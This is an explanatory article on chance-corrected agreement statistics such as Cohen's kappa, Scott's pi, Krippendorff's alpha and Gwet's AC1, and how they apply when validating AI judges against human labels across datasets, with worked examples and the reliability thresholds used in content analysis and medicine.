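# Chance-Corrected Agreement Statistics for Comparing Alignment Evaluations Across Datasets

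## Why can the same accuracy mean different things on two datasets?

Chance-corrected agreement statistics measure how often two raters give the same label to the same item, after allowing for the matches expected by chance. They matter to AI alignment because researchers now leave much of their grading to a judge, an AI model that labels, scores or compares other models' outputs in place of a person. Before relying on a judge, researchers compare its labels with human ones and usually summarize the result as observed agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same label. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines agreement this way. If the human label counts as the right answer, observed agreement is the judge's accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that the established benchmarks for judges still lead with this figure,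 which is not corrected for chance.

Suppose a team checks one judge on two hypothetical datasets. The first contains pairs of answers to ordinary questions. A person has picked the better answer in each pair, choosing the one on the left half the time. The second contains single responses, and a person has marked 10% of them as harmful and the rest as harmless.

| | Preference pairs | Harm labels |
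|---|---|---|
| Mix of labels | 50% left, 50% right | 10% harmful, 90% harmless |
| Judge matches a human | 72% | 90% |
| Two humans match each other | 70% | 94% |

The judge's accuracy is 18 points higher on the harm labels than on the preference pairs. Relative to human agreement, however, it does better on the preference pairs, where it matches a human slightly more often than a second human would. On the harm labels, its rate of matching a human is four points below a second human's. Neither comparison reliably shows which dataset the judge does better on. Answering that requires correcting for both chance agreement and noise in the human labels, using the formulas introduced later.

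### Two ways to check a judge

The preference pairs follow the pairwise comparison set-up in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), where a judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The paper's main test was MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions on which people had compared the answers of several chatbots. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched humans on 85% of the comparisons, and humans matched each other on 81%. The paper also reports a random judge's score beside these figures, but many later studies omitted this baseline.

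Reward models are tested in the same way. A reward model gives each answer a single number for its quality, and developers use that number as a target when they train a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, which counts how often the model gives the "chosen" answer to a prompt a higher number than the "rejected" one. More recent work applies pairwise tests beyond text. For *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for editing video with sound, 13 people compared edited clips. The main judge matched them on 67.0% of pairs, and they matched each other on 71.1%.

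In the other set-up, the judge looks at one answer alone. Zheng and colleagues had it assign a score, but many evaluations now ask for a yes or a no. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes the common form, in which evaluators break a broad judgement into separate criteria and the judge marks each as met or unmet. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, uses this method. Six annotators decided whether model responses committed particular violations. The judge agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9%. Safety researchers often ask only whether the response is harmful.

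*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with three experts on each of 100 samples, both on overall preference and on separate criteria. On overall preference, the best judge matched the majority label, the one most of an item's raters chose, 75.3% of the time. On the separate criteria, the judges agreed with the humans 89–98% of the time when the humans saw a violation, but only 22–49% of the time when the humans thought the criterion was satisfied. A single accuracy figure blends those two rates in proportions that depend on how often the humans saw violations in the dataset.

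### The floor: matches that come by luck

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, but a judge can score well above zero without any skill. A judge that picks blindly between two answers on balanced pairs will match a human about half the time. On the harm labels, giving the same answer every time scores far higher. Prevalence is the share of items that truly have the label of interest, here "harmful". Rao and Callison-Burch show in a worked example that at a prevalence of 10%, a predictor that always answers "no" is right on 90% of items. That equals the judge's accuracy in the invented dataset, although the predictor has learned nothing about harm.

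A judge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than one that calls every response harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. A judge that calls them all harmless matches the human labels on 900. A judge that correctly flags 60 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones also matches on 900. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two judges, since both score 90%, but only the second would help a team that wants to catch harmful outputs.

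Real safety data look much like this. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people and an AI judge labeled 1,050 responses from seven models for whether each went along with a malicious request. The judge agreed with the first annotator on 95.43% of responses and with the second on 92.57%; the annotators agreed with each other on 92.57%. The first annotator flagged only 161 responses and the second 103, so a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with them on 84.7% and 90.2%. The real judge beats that baseline by about 11 percentage points for the first annotator, but by little more than two for the second.

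The same study shows how much the floor can vary within one project. The judge flagged 163 of the 1,050 audited responses (15.5%) but only 3.66% of the full corpus of 41,944, because the mix of responses differed. Labelling every response in that corpus "safe" would match 96.3% of the judge's labels, which is higher than the judge's own best score against a human in the audit.

Any dominant label raises the agreement expected by chance, so this can happen even when harm is not rare. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether the source documents supported the claims in legal answers, and pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on average. But 86% of the answers were labeled "fully supported". Two raters who each assigned that label at random to 86% of answers would agree on at least 74%.

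The number of options also matters. In RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so a random guess succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on tests with two answers. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Malik and colleagues chose harder questions, but some of the drop may also come from the format, since the good answer now has to score higher than three others instead of one.

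Prevalence affects accuracy even when a judge never guesses. Suppose a judge agrees with humans on 95% of violations and 40% of satisfied criteria, both within the ranges from the co-scientist study. Its accuracy is 89.5% if nine items in ten are violations, but 67.5% if half are. An evaluator comparing these figures might conclude that the judge works well on one subject and not the other, even though its rates of agreement on violations and on satisfied criteria are the same for both subjects.

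### The ceiling: noise in the human labels

People do not always agree on labels, which limits how high a score can be. Human-human agreement is the rate at which two people give the same label to the same items. The ceiling is the highest score any predictor could reach against a given set of imperfect human labels.

The rate at which two people agree with each other can differ from the rate at which a judge agrees with a person, though many papers treat the two as one quantity. Suppose that on every pair in a dataset, 80% of people would prefer one particular answer. Two people drawn at random agree when both prefer it or both prefer the other, which happens 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A predictor that always picks the popular answer matches a random person 80% of the time, because only the person's choice varies, whereas both choices vary when two people are compared. A judge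 can therefore match people more often than they match each other without superhuman insight, as in the invented preference data, where the judge matches people 72% of the time and they match each other 70% of the time.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports its results alongside a chance level and a ceiling. Panels of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony, and split three to two on 46.6% of the pairs. Random guessing scores 50%. The average designer agreed with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a ceiling. A second estimate of the ceiling, 76.7%, assumes a predictor that gets every clear majority right and guesses at random on the close splits. Nine existing judges and scoring models scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, and a small model that the team trained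 on the designers' choices reached 61.1%.

An accuracy of 61.1% on this dataset covers a little under half the distance from guessing to the average designer, though it would be a poor score on most benchmarks. The existing systems scored barely above chance. Zhu and colleagues call absolute accuracy misleading on its own, and say that a score above 78% on their data should make readers suspect an error, such as test answers leaking into the training data. Estimating a ceiling well is harder than these two figures suggest, but even a rough estimate changes how we interpret the result.

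Ceilings differ between datasets because some questions divide people more than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studies a medical dataset in which physicians marked whether an AI model's response met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, which limits the ceiling. They also answered "met" 77.0% of the time, which raises the floor, so the range between the two is narrower than the accuracy scale suggests. The paper cites a similar pattern from pathology, where specialists reading breast biopsies reach 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells. A test set with many borderline cases would limit the score of any judge, however good.

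Agreement also depends on how researchers combine the human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that reached 83% agreement when it had to match at least one expert, but only 51% when it had to match the experts' majority label. When experts disagree, the more lenient rule accepts more than one label as correct, which raises both the agreement expected by chance and the highest agreement a judge can realistically reach.

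### What a comparison across datasets is for

Three practical decisions depend on reading accuracy figures correctly, and the most obvious is the choice of a judge. If two developers test their judges on different datasets, the judge with the higher accuracy may have had the easier test, and a buyer who compares only the accuracies could pick the worse judge.

A team may also compare accuracies across datasets to decide where to trust a judge it already has. Norman and colleagues scored the model GPT-4o on three datasets, and it matched the reference labels on 83.2% of MT-Bench, 66.7% of JudgeBench (pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and 88.3% of RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2). The gaps may reflect real differences in skill, but they may also reflect differences in the labels. MT-Bench's labels are based on people's preferences, which leave more room for honest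 disagreement than the objective correctness used in JudgeBench. In the healthcare review, agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, but ranking medical tasks by how safely their grading could be automated would be guesswork without each study's floor and ceiling. Still, not all of the variation is an artefact. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that judges' reliability varies substantially with the dataset, the property being evaluated and the form of the human annotation.

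Averaging scores over tasks treats a point on one task as worth a point on any other. That is doubtful when one task leaves 50 points between guessing and the best possible score and another leaves 15. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared LLM judges with human labels on 20 datasets, and readers of a table that large look first for an overall score. RewardBench 2 gives an overall score, which is the unweighted mean of six domains. Its top model averaged 84.1, with 66.3 on following precise instructions and 98.4 on spotting off-topic answers.

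The tools for dealing with luck and human noise are older than AI judges, and two fields shaped their use. In content analysis, a social science method in which people sort texts or other material into categories, researchers needed to know whether different coders would sort the same material alike. Medical researchers needed to know whether two clinicians who read the same scan or examined the same patient would reach the same diagnosis. Both fields compared people with people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Correlation* that the statistics therefore rest on assumptions about how humans make mistakes that may not hold for a machine.

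## How do kappa, alpha and related statistics correct for chance?

The best-known chance-corrected statistics share one formula. Write Po for observed agreement and Pe for expected agreement, the share of items on which two raters would match by chance. The score is

(Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A score of 1 means the raters agreed on every item, 0 means they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means they agreed less often than that.

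The formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose two raters both know the right label for a share k of the items and both guess on the rest. They match on every item they know and on a share Pe of the items they guess on, so Po = k + (1 − k) × Pe. Solving for k gives the formula. Under this model, the score is the share of items whose labels both raters know, but only if Pe is a reasonable estimate of how often their guesses match.

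The invented judge from earlier matched a person on 72% of preference pairs and 90% of harm labels. Expected agreement on the evenly split pairs is 50%, so the judge's score is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. If the judge and the person each call 10% of responses harmful, two raters labeling at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of responses (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The judge's score on harm is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is also 0.44 despite the 18-point gap in accuracy. The same calculation for two humans gives 0.40 on the preference pairs and 0.67 on the harm labels, so the judge falls well short of human-human agreement on harm.

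These scores depend on the expected agreement of 82%. If chance instead means tossing a coin between "harmful" and "harmless", expected agreement is 50% on both datasets and the judge's score on the harm labels is 0.80. Observed agreement is calculated directly from the data, but expected agreement requires a model of how raters would choose labels if they ignored the items. Moss (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, notes that Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha differ only in this model.

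### One table, several models of chance

A small table from Rao and Callison-Burch makes the differences easy to see. Here it describes a judge and a person who label 100 responses:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Human: harmless | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judge catches half of the harmful responses and raises no false alarms. Observed agreement is 0.95.

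The oldest correction is S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954 to adjust for the number of available labels. Under S, chance means every label is equally likely, so expected agreement is 1 divided by the number of labels. In the table that gives 0.5, and S is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.90. With two labels, S is always twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it ranks judges exactly as accuracy does. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) counts at least five reinventions of S with minor variations. Medical papers often call the two-label version PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), and Randolph's kappa extends S to more than two raters.

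A researcher can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. If the instructions behind the table had offered a third option, "unclear", and neither rater had chosen it, S would have risen from 0.90 to 0.925 without any change in the labels given. To remove this weakness, Scott (1955), in *Reliability of Content Analysis*, proposed pi, which estimates chance agreement from the labels that the raters actually gave. It pools the raters' labels because it assumes that any rater's random choices would follow the same distribution. The judge and the person together gave 200 labels, of which 15 (7.5%) were "harmful", so expected agreement is 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.861, and pi is 0.640.

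Pi works only for two raters. In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended it to any fixed number of raters per item by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three people split two to one on a response, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the response's agreement is one third. Expected agreement still comes from the pooled label frequencies. Fleiss called the result kappa, although it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, trace a good deal of later confusion to that name. When a paper reports "kappa" for three or more annotators, the statistic is often Fleiss'.

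Cohen (1960) introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. According to Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) in *Cross-replication Reliability*, Cohen believed that two raters need not share the same label frequencies, so he computed chance agreement from each rater's own frequencies. In the table, the person labels 10% of the items "harmful" and the judge labels 5% "harmful". By chance, they would both choose "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.05 of the items and "harmless" on 0.90 × 0.95, which adds up to 0.86. Kappa is therefore 0.09 / 0.14 = 0.643.

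Gwet argued that pi and kappa misjudge chance agreement when one label dominates, and developed AC1 in response. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters check 125 people for a trait and agree on 94.4% of them, yet pi is slightly below zero. Both raters found the trait in nearly everyone. Gwet expected such raters to count as highly reliable.

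Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess on only some items, choosing either label with equal probability, and label the rest correctly. Two raters therefore match half the time when at least one is guessing. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one label. The estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when every label is the same. Expected agreement is half the estimate, or 2p(1 − p). For the table, the estimated rate of guessing is 0.278, expected agreement is 0.139 and AC1 is 0.942.

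| Statistic | Model of chance | Expected agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | none | none | 0.950 |
| AC1 | raters guess on some items only | 0.139 | 0.942 |
| S | every label equally likely | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Phi | none (a correlation) | none | 0.688 |
| Cohen's kappa | each rater's own label frequencies | 0.860 | 0.643 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | pooled frequencies, small-sample correction | 0.861 | 0.641 |
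| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | pooled frequencies | 0.861 | 0.640 |

The scores fall into two groups because the chance models give very different estimates of how many of the 95 matches would be expected by chance. Kappa's estimate is 86, which leaves 14 possible matches beyond chance, and the judge achieved 9 of them. The estimate for S is 50, and the judge achieved 45 of the remaining 50. The estimate for AC1 is only about 14.

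With two labels, AC1's expected agreement is exactly 1 minus pi's (0.139 and 0.861 in the table). As one label becomes rarer, pi's expected agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0. The two are equal only when the labels split evenly, and expected agreement is then 0.5 under every model in the table, apart from alpha's small correction. The choice of coefficient therefore hardly matters for pairwise preferences if both raters pick left and right about equally often. It matters more when one label is rare, as with safety labels, because the same judge can look excellent under one coefficient and mediocre under another.

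Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is a better choice than kappa. However, a judge that called all 100 responses harmless would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.89, because AC1 assumes that raters seldom guess when the mix of labels is lopsided. That assumption may be sensible for two trained clinicians, but it is much harder to defend for a model that may answer "harmless" by default. S has the same problem in a milder form, with a score of 0.80. Kappa and its relatives are stricter, but their values also change with the prevalence of the label.

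### Alpha, built from disagreements

Krippendorff's alpha looks different on paper because it counts disagreements. Artstein and Poesio trace it to the analysis of variance. If raters give numbers, one can compare how much the labels vary within an item with how much they vary over the whole dataset. When raters agree perfectly, the first quantity is zero. When their labels have nothing to do with the items, the two are equal. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio:

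alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is observed disagreement, the average distance between two labels for the same item. De is expected disagreement, the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. The distance can be a squared difference between numbers, or 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so one formula works for several kinds of scale.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) sets out the calculation in steps, applied here to the table of 100 responses. Pairing the two labels on each response in both orders gives 200 pairs. Ten of them mismatch, because each of the five disputed responses counts twice, so the observed disagreement, Do, is 10/200, or 0.05. The expected disagreement, De, is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200, without replacement, differ. With 15 "harmful" labels and 185 "harmless" ones, De is 2 × 15 × 185 /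 (200 × 199), or 0.1394. Alpha is 1 − 0.05 / 0.1394 = 0.641.

Scott's pi comes from the same bag, except that the first label goes back in before the second draw. For unordered labels this is the whole difference between alpha and Fleiss' kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation for two-valued data with N items and R raters:

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / (N × R)

In the table, the last term is 0.36 / 200, or about 0.002. For three judges, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, it is about 0.001. Reporting both statistics on complete two-valued data therefore adds almost no information over reporting one.

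Alpha is useful as a separate statistic when items have different numbers of labels, which often happens because annotators label only part of a dataset. Krippendorff forms all ordered pairs of labels within an item and gives each pair a weight of 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels on that item. Each label then counts once in total, regardless of how many other labels the item has. An item with a single label has no pairs and is excluded.

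Krippendorff's example has four raters and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. One item has only one label, which cannot be paired, so 40 usable labels remain. On another item, three raters chose category 2 and one chose category 3. Those four labels form 12 ordered pairs, six of which match. Each pair has a weight of one third, so the item adds 2 to the tally of matches and 2 to the tally of mismatches. The weighted mismatches across all items total 8, so Do is 8/40, or 0.20. De is 0.78, and alpha is 0.743.

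That figure treats the five categories as names with no order. If they are points on a scale, a 1 against a 4 is a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2, and the distance function can reflect this. For numerical scores, Krippendorff squares the difference, so the first disagreement counts nine times as much as the second. For ranks, where the gaps have no fixed size, he adds all the labels at the ranks in between to half the labels at each end, then squares the total. Raters in the example used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times. Before squaring, the distance from 1 to 2 is 4.5 + 6.5 = 11, and from 1 to 3 it is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5.

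On the same labels, alpha rises from 0.743 with unordered categories to 0.815 with ranks and 0.849 with numerical scores, because three quarters of the mismatched labels are only one step apart. Real data can show a much larger increase. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read 40 newspaper articles and rated, on a four-point scale, how strong each article made a political challenger look. Alpha was 0.48 with the ratings treated as unordered categories and 0.76 with them treated as ranks.

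Comparing two alphas therefore means little unless both use the same distance function. Even then, alphas for ranks may not be comparable, because the rank distance depends on how often raters used each rank. A disagreement between 1 and 2 can count more in one dataset than in another.

Cohen introduced a similar refinement, weighted kappa, in 1968. The researcher assigns a weight to every possible pair of labels, with larger weights for worse disagreements, and then subtracts the ratio of observed to expected disagreement from 1. Alpha has the same form, but weighted kappa calculates expected disagreement from each rater's own label frequencies instead of the pooled frequencies.

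In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information, and checks, and disagree on 12. Six disagreements are between a statement and a request. The other six are between a request and a check, and are treated as half as serious. Weighted kappa and alpha are both 0.816, while their unweighted counterparts, Cohen's kappa and pi, are 0.801 and 0.800. Adding weights changes the result by about 0.015, while switching between pooled and individual frequencies changes it by less than 0.002. For judges that give scores from 1 to 5, the choice of weights deserves more attention than the choice between weighted kappa and alpha. It is also harder to make, because several sets of weights may be defensible and each produces its own score.

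### When several correlations are one number

Many judge evaluations report a correlation with human labels instead of, or alongside, an agreement statistic. The five common ones are Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. They can measure different things on graded scores, but they are all equal on two-valued labels, as Rao and Callison-Burch explain, provided that the judge and the human each use both labels at least once.

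On binary labels, phi, the Matthews coefficient, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b all equal Pearson's r. Phi and the Matthews coefficient are Pearson's r applied to zeros and ones. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r applied to ranks, but all the zeros tie for one rank and all the ones tie for another. Ranking therefore only replaces zero and one with two other numbers in the same order, which leaves Pearson's r unchanged. Kendall's tau-b compares items two at a time. In the table of 100 responses, pairing each of the 5 that both raters called harmful with each of the 90 that both called harmless gives 450 pairs that the judge and human put in the same order. They put no pairs in opposite orders, because the judge raised no false alarms. Dividing 450 by tau-b's correction for ties, √(5 × 10 × 90 × 95), gives 0.688, and the formula for phi is the same.

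Reporting Pearson, Spearman and Kendall on yes-or-no labels therefore amounts to a single check. Cohen's kappa adds information because its denominator differs from phi's, although their numerators are the same apart from a factor of two. Rao and Callison-Burch show that kappa can never be further from zero than phi, and that the two differ only when the judge and human use "harmful" at different rates. In the table, the human flags twice as many responses as the judge, and kappa is 0.643 while phi is 0.688. In another example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the human marks 50 of 100 items positive and the judge marks 60, giving a kappa of 0.400 and a phi of 0.408.

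The gap does not show which rater labels responses "harmful" more often. If the off-diagonal cells of the table were swapped, the judge would flag all 5 responses that the person considered harmful, plus 5 that the person considered harmless. Accuracy and every coefficient discussed so far would stay the same, even though the original judge misses half of the harmful responses and the new one flags twice as many responses as the person does. Distinguishing the two judges requires the table itself or each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

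Rao and Callison-Burch also audited how 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators report agreement. They classed eleven as mainly about graded scores, seven as pairwise, three as yes-or-no, two as ensembles of judges and one as multi-class. They flagged no paper for reporting several correlations on raw yes-or-no labels, so their warning about redundant correlations is mostly preventive. The papers that list several correlations do so on graded scores, where the figures can differ. The more common fault was not reporting how ties, invalid outputs and abstentions were handled in the calculation.

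### Are a judge and a person interchangeable?

Unlike Cohen's kappa, pi, Fleiss' kappa and alpha treat raters as interchangeable, so the agreement expected by chance doesn't depend on who gave which label. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes this as giving every rater the same underlying rate of positive labels. This is a reasonable idealisation for annotators from one pool with the same training, but it is less obviously right for an AI model and a person.

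Pi and kappa can differ when two raters flag responses at different rates, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a judge and a person label 100 responses and agree on 50 of them, 25 harmful and 25 harmless. If the other 50 split evenly, with each rater flagging 25 that the other doesn't, each rater flags half of the responses, and both pi and kappa are 0. If the person instead flags all 50 and the judge flags none of them, the person flags 75 responses in total and the judge flags 25. Half of the pooled labels are still harmful, so pi is still 0. But kappa's expected agreement falls from 0.5 to 0.375, which raises kappa to 0.2.

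Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a defect. They take reliability to mean that other raters could reproduce the labels, and they see a systematic difference between raters as evidence that they could not. They argue that a statistic that goes up when raters use the labels in different proportions no longer measures whether the data are reliable. They therefore reject kappa for this purpose and propose alpha as the standard.

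Artstein and Poesio agree that pi and alpha are the right tools for reliability, but they find kappa's behaviour less paradoxical. They compare it to consulting two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". The two will often disagree, so their advice is not very reproducible, but when they do agree, their agreement is more convincing than it would be from two analysts of the same temperament. The judge in the second version of the example resembles the pessimist. It flags fewer responses than the person does, but the person also flagged every response that it flagged. Its labels therefore carry some information about harm, despite its stricter threshold for flagging, and kappa reflects that information while pi does not.

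Rao and Callison-Burch describe kappa as penalising a judge whose label frequencies differ from the human's, while Hayes and Krippendorff complain that it rewards such differences. These claims are consistent because the first compares kappa with phi and the second compares it with pi. When judge and human are positively associated but their label frequencies differ, kappa is higher than pi and lower than phi. In the extreme case, pi is 0, kappa is 0.2 and phi is 0.33.

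The choice of statistic should depend on how the team plans to use the judge. If the judge will do part of an annotation job and its labels will be mixed with human ones, a shift in label frequencies damages the dataset. Alpha, computed with the judge as one more rater, fully penalizes that shift. If the team wants to know whether the judge can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and could adjust its threshold afterwards, kappa or phi is more informative. Most validation studies test the judge against human labels as the standard. Alpha treats both sets of labels as draws from one pool, which doesn't fit that design, so Cohen's kappa is the more natural default.

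The practical difference is usually small. In the table of 100 responses, kappa exceeds pi by only 0.003, even though the person flags twice as many responses as the judge. Artstein and Poesio show that the gap grows with the difference in the raters' label frequencies and shrinks as agreement or the number of raters increases. In one of their studies, with 18 annotators, the pooled and individual versions never differed beyond the third decimal place.

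Cohen's kappa compares only two raters, so it is inconvenient for datasets with several human labels per item. Wong and colleagues' cross-kappa compares two groups of raters by forming every pair that takes one label from each group. It treats raters within a group as interchangeable, but not the two groups. With one label per item in each group, it reduces to Cohen's kappa. They developed it to compare annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who had labeled facial expressions in the same videos. It would suit comparing a panel of people with a judge just as well, perhaps with the judge run several times.

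Evaluators who compare judge-human agreement with agreement among humans also need to use the same coefficient for both. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *DeepSurvey* for a system that writes literature surveys. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.646 between their judge and human experts and 0.696 between the humans. The audit records that *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, the study of 20 datasets, used Cohen's kappa to score judges on categorical labels but Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among people. This mismatch will rarely matter much when the data are complete and unordered. With ordered labels, using an unweighted kappa for the judge and a rank-based alpha for the humans could make the judge look far worse than it is, as the jump from 0.48 to 0.76 on the newspaper ratings suggests.

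## What level of agreement do content analysis and medicine require?

The *DeepSurvey* judge agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.646. A content analyst would normally reject labels with that score, because the field's usual minimum is 0.667, but a medical researcher could describe it as "substantial". The two fields developed their standards for different uses of labels, and labels from AI judges have a third use.

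### Content analysis: could someone else repeat the coding?

Krippendorff (1992) argues in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* that nobody can check coders' data directly against reality, because every description of reality is somebody's observation. Researchers can only check whether several coders who follow the same procedure on the same texts produce the same data.

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a program for coding texts, distinguishes three properties of labels. Labels are stable if the same coder assigns them again on a second pass, replicable if other coders working independently assign the same ones, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but content analysts test replicability because trusted standards are rare, and a team that had one for its whole dataset wouldn't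 need coders.

Running an AI judge twice on the same responses tests only its stability, and a judge can make the same mistake both times. Comparing the judge with a small human-labeled sample tests its accuracy, but the human labels are a suitable standard only if other people would have given the same ones. Researchers therefore need to test the replicability of the human labels before they interpret the judge's score.

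For that test, Krippendorff requires coders to work alone, without discussing the task, and to rely only on identical written instructions. Their qualifications must be common enough that other people could replace them, and the researchers must document any training. Hayes and Krippendorff add that the items should be a random sample, or close to one, of the material in question. Breaking these rules usually inflates agreement. Coders who know each other well, or who settle doubtful cases by consensus, will agree more often, but a new team with only the written instructions may not reproduce their labels.

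Most of these habits carry over to AI judges. Annotators should label responses before they see the judge's verdict, since otherwise they may go along with it. The judge's prompt should contain the same instructions the annotators received. If the annotators also had an hour of training that the prompt leaves out, some of the disagreement may come from the missing training rather than a weakness in the judge. The responses used to measure agreement should also be sampled at random. In the safety audit by Mishra and colleagues, the judge flagged a much larger share of the audited responses than of the full corpus, so its agreement with people in the audit is a poor estimate of its agreement on the corpus.

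### Where 0.800 and 0.667 come from

Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes two limits for alpha from Krippendorff's 2004 textbook. Researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit" when tentative conclusions are acceptable. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives the same limits from the 2019 edition and advises researchers to aim for 1.000, even if they never reach it.

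Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the higher limit to a practical remark in the 1980 edition, where Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. Suppose a researcher codes newspaper articles for their tone and for the type of politician they cover, then looks for a relationship between the two. Random coding errors weaken the relationship in the data, and with enough errors the researcher will miss it. Krippendorff added that this argument requires the disagreement to be random. Errors that follow a pattern can make a relationship appear where none exists.

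According to Hayes and Krippendorff, the required level of agreement is so far above zero because labels can easily beat chance and still contain too many errors to use. Researchers often test whether agreement is significantly better than chance, but Hayes and Krippendorff consider that test irrelevant to reliability. The important questions are how far the labels fall short of perfect agreement and whether the later analysis can tolerate the shortfall.

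They also show that a single score isn't enough to tell whether data meet a minimum. Their five readers rated newspaper articles with an alpha of 0.76, treating the ratings as ranks. To estimate how much this could vary, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 random resamples from the pairs of ratings and recalculated alpha each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They put the probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 at about 1%, and below 0.80 at about 95%. The ratings therefore meet a minimum of 0.70 but not 0.80.

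Validation samples for AI judges are often small enough that the uncertainty in kappa matters. A judge that matches a person on 91 of 100 evenly split items has a kappa of 0.82, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.93. A team that requires a kappa of 0.80 would need a larger sample to show that this judge qualifies.

Content analysts have not always followed their field's standards for reliability. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, examined 200 content analyses and found that researchers often failed to report reliability or relied on percent agreement.

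### Medicine: verbal bands

In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch divided kappa values into six bands and gave each a verbal label. They called the divisions arbitrary, but researchers in many fields now use the bands to interpret their results. The table shows the bands beside Krippendorff's limits for alpha.

| Score | Landis and Koch's label | Under Krippendorff's limits |
|---|---|---|
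| Below 0 | Poor | Reject |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Reject |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Reject |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Reject |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Reject below 0.667; tentative conclusions from 0.667 to 0.800 |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Accept |

Labels such as "moderate" only describe agreement, but Wong and colleagues say that journals typically expect a score above 0.6, a threshold they attribute to Landis and Koch. The labels can also make agreement sound better than it is. If two raters each split their yes-or-no answers evenly, a "moderate" kappa of 0.50 means they disagree on one item in four.

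Neither set of cut-offs means much unless the researcher specifies the coefficient. For the judge in the earlier table of 100 responses, alpha is 0.641, below Krippendorff's lower limit, but AC1 is 0.942, above his higher one. A team that chose its coefficient after seeing the data could therefore choose whether the judge passed.

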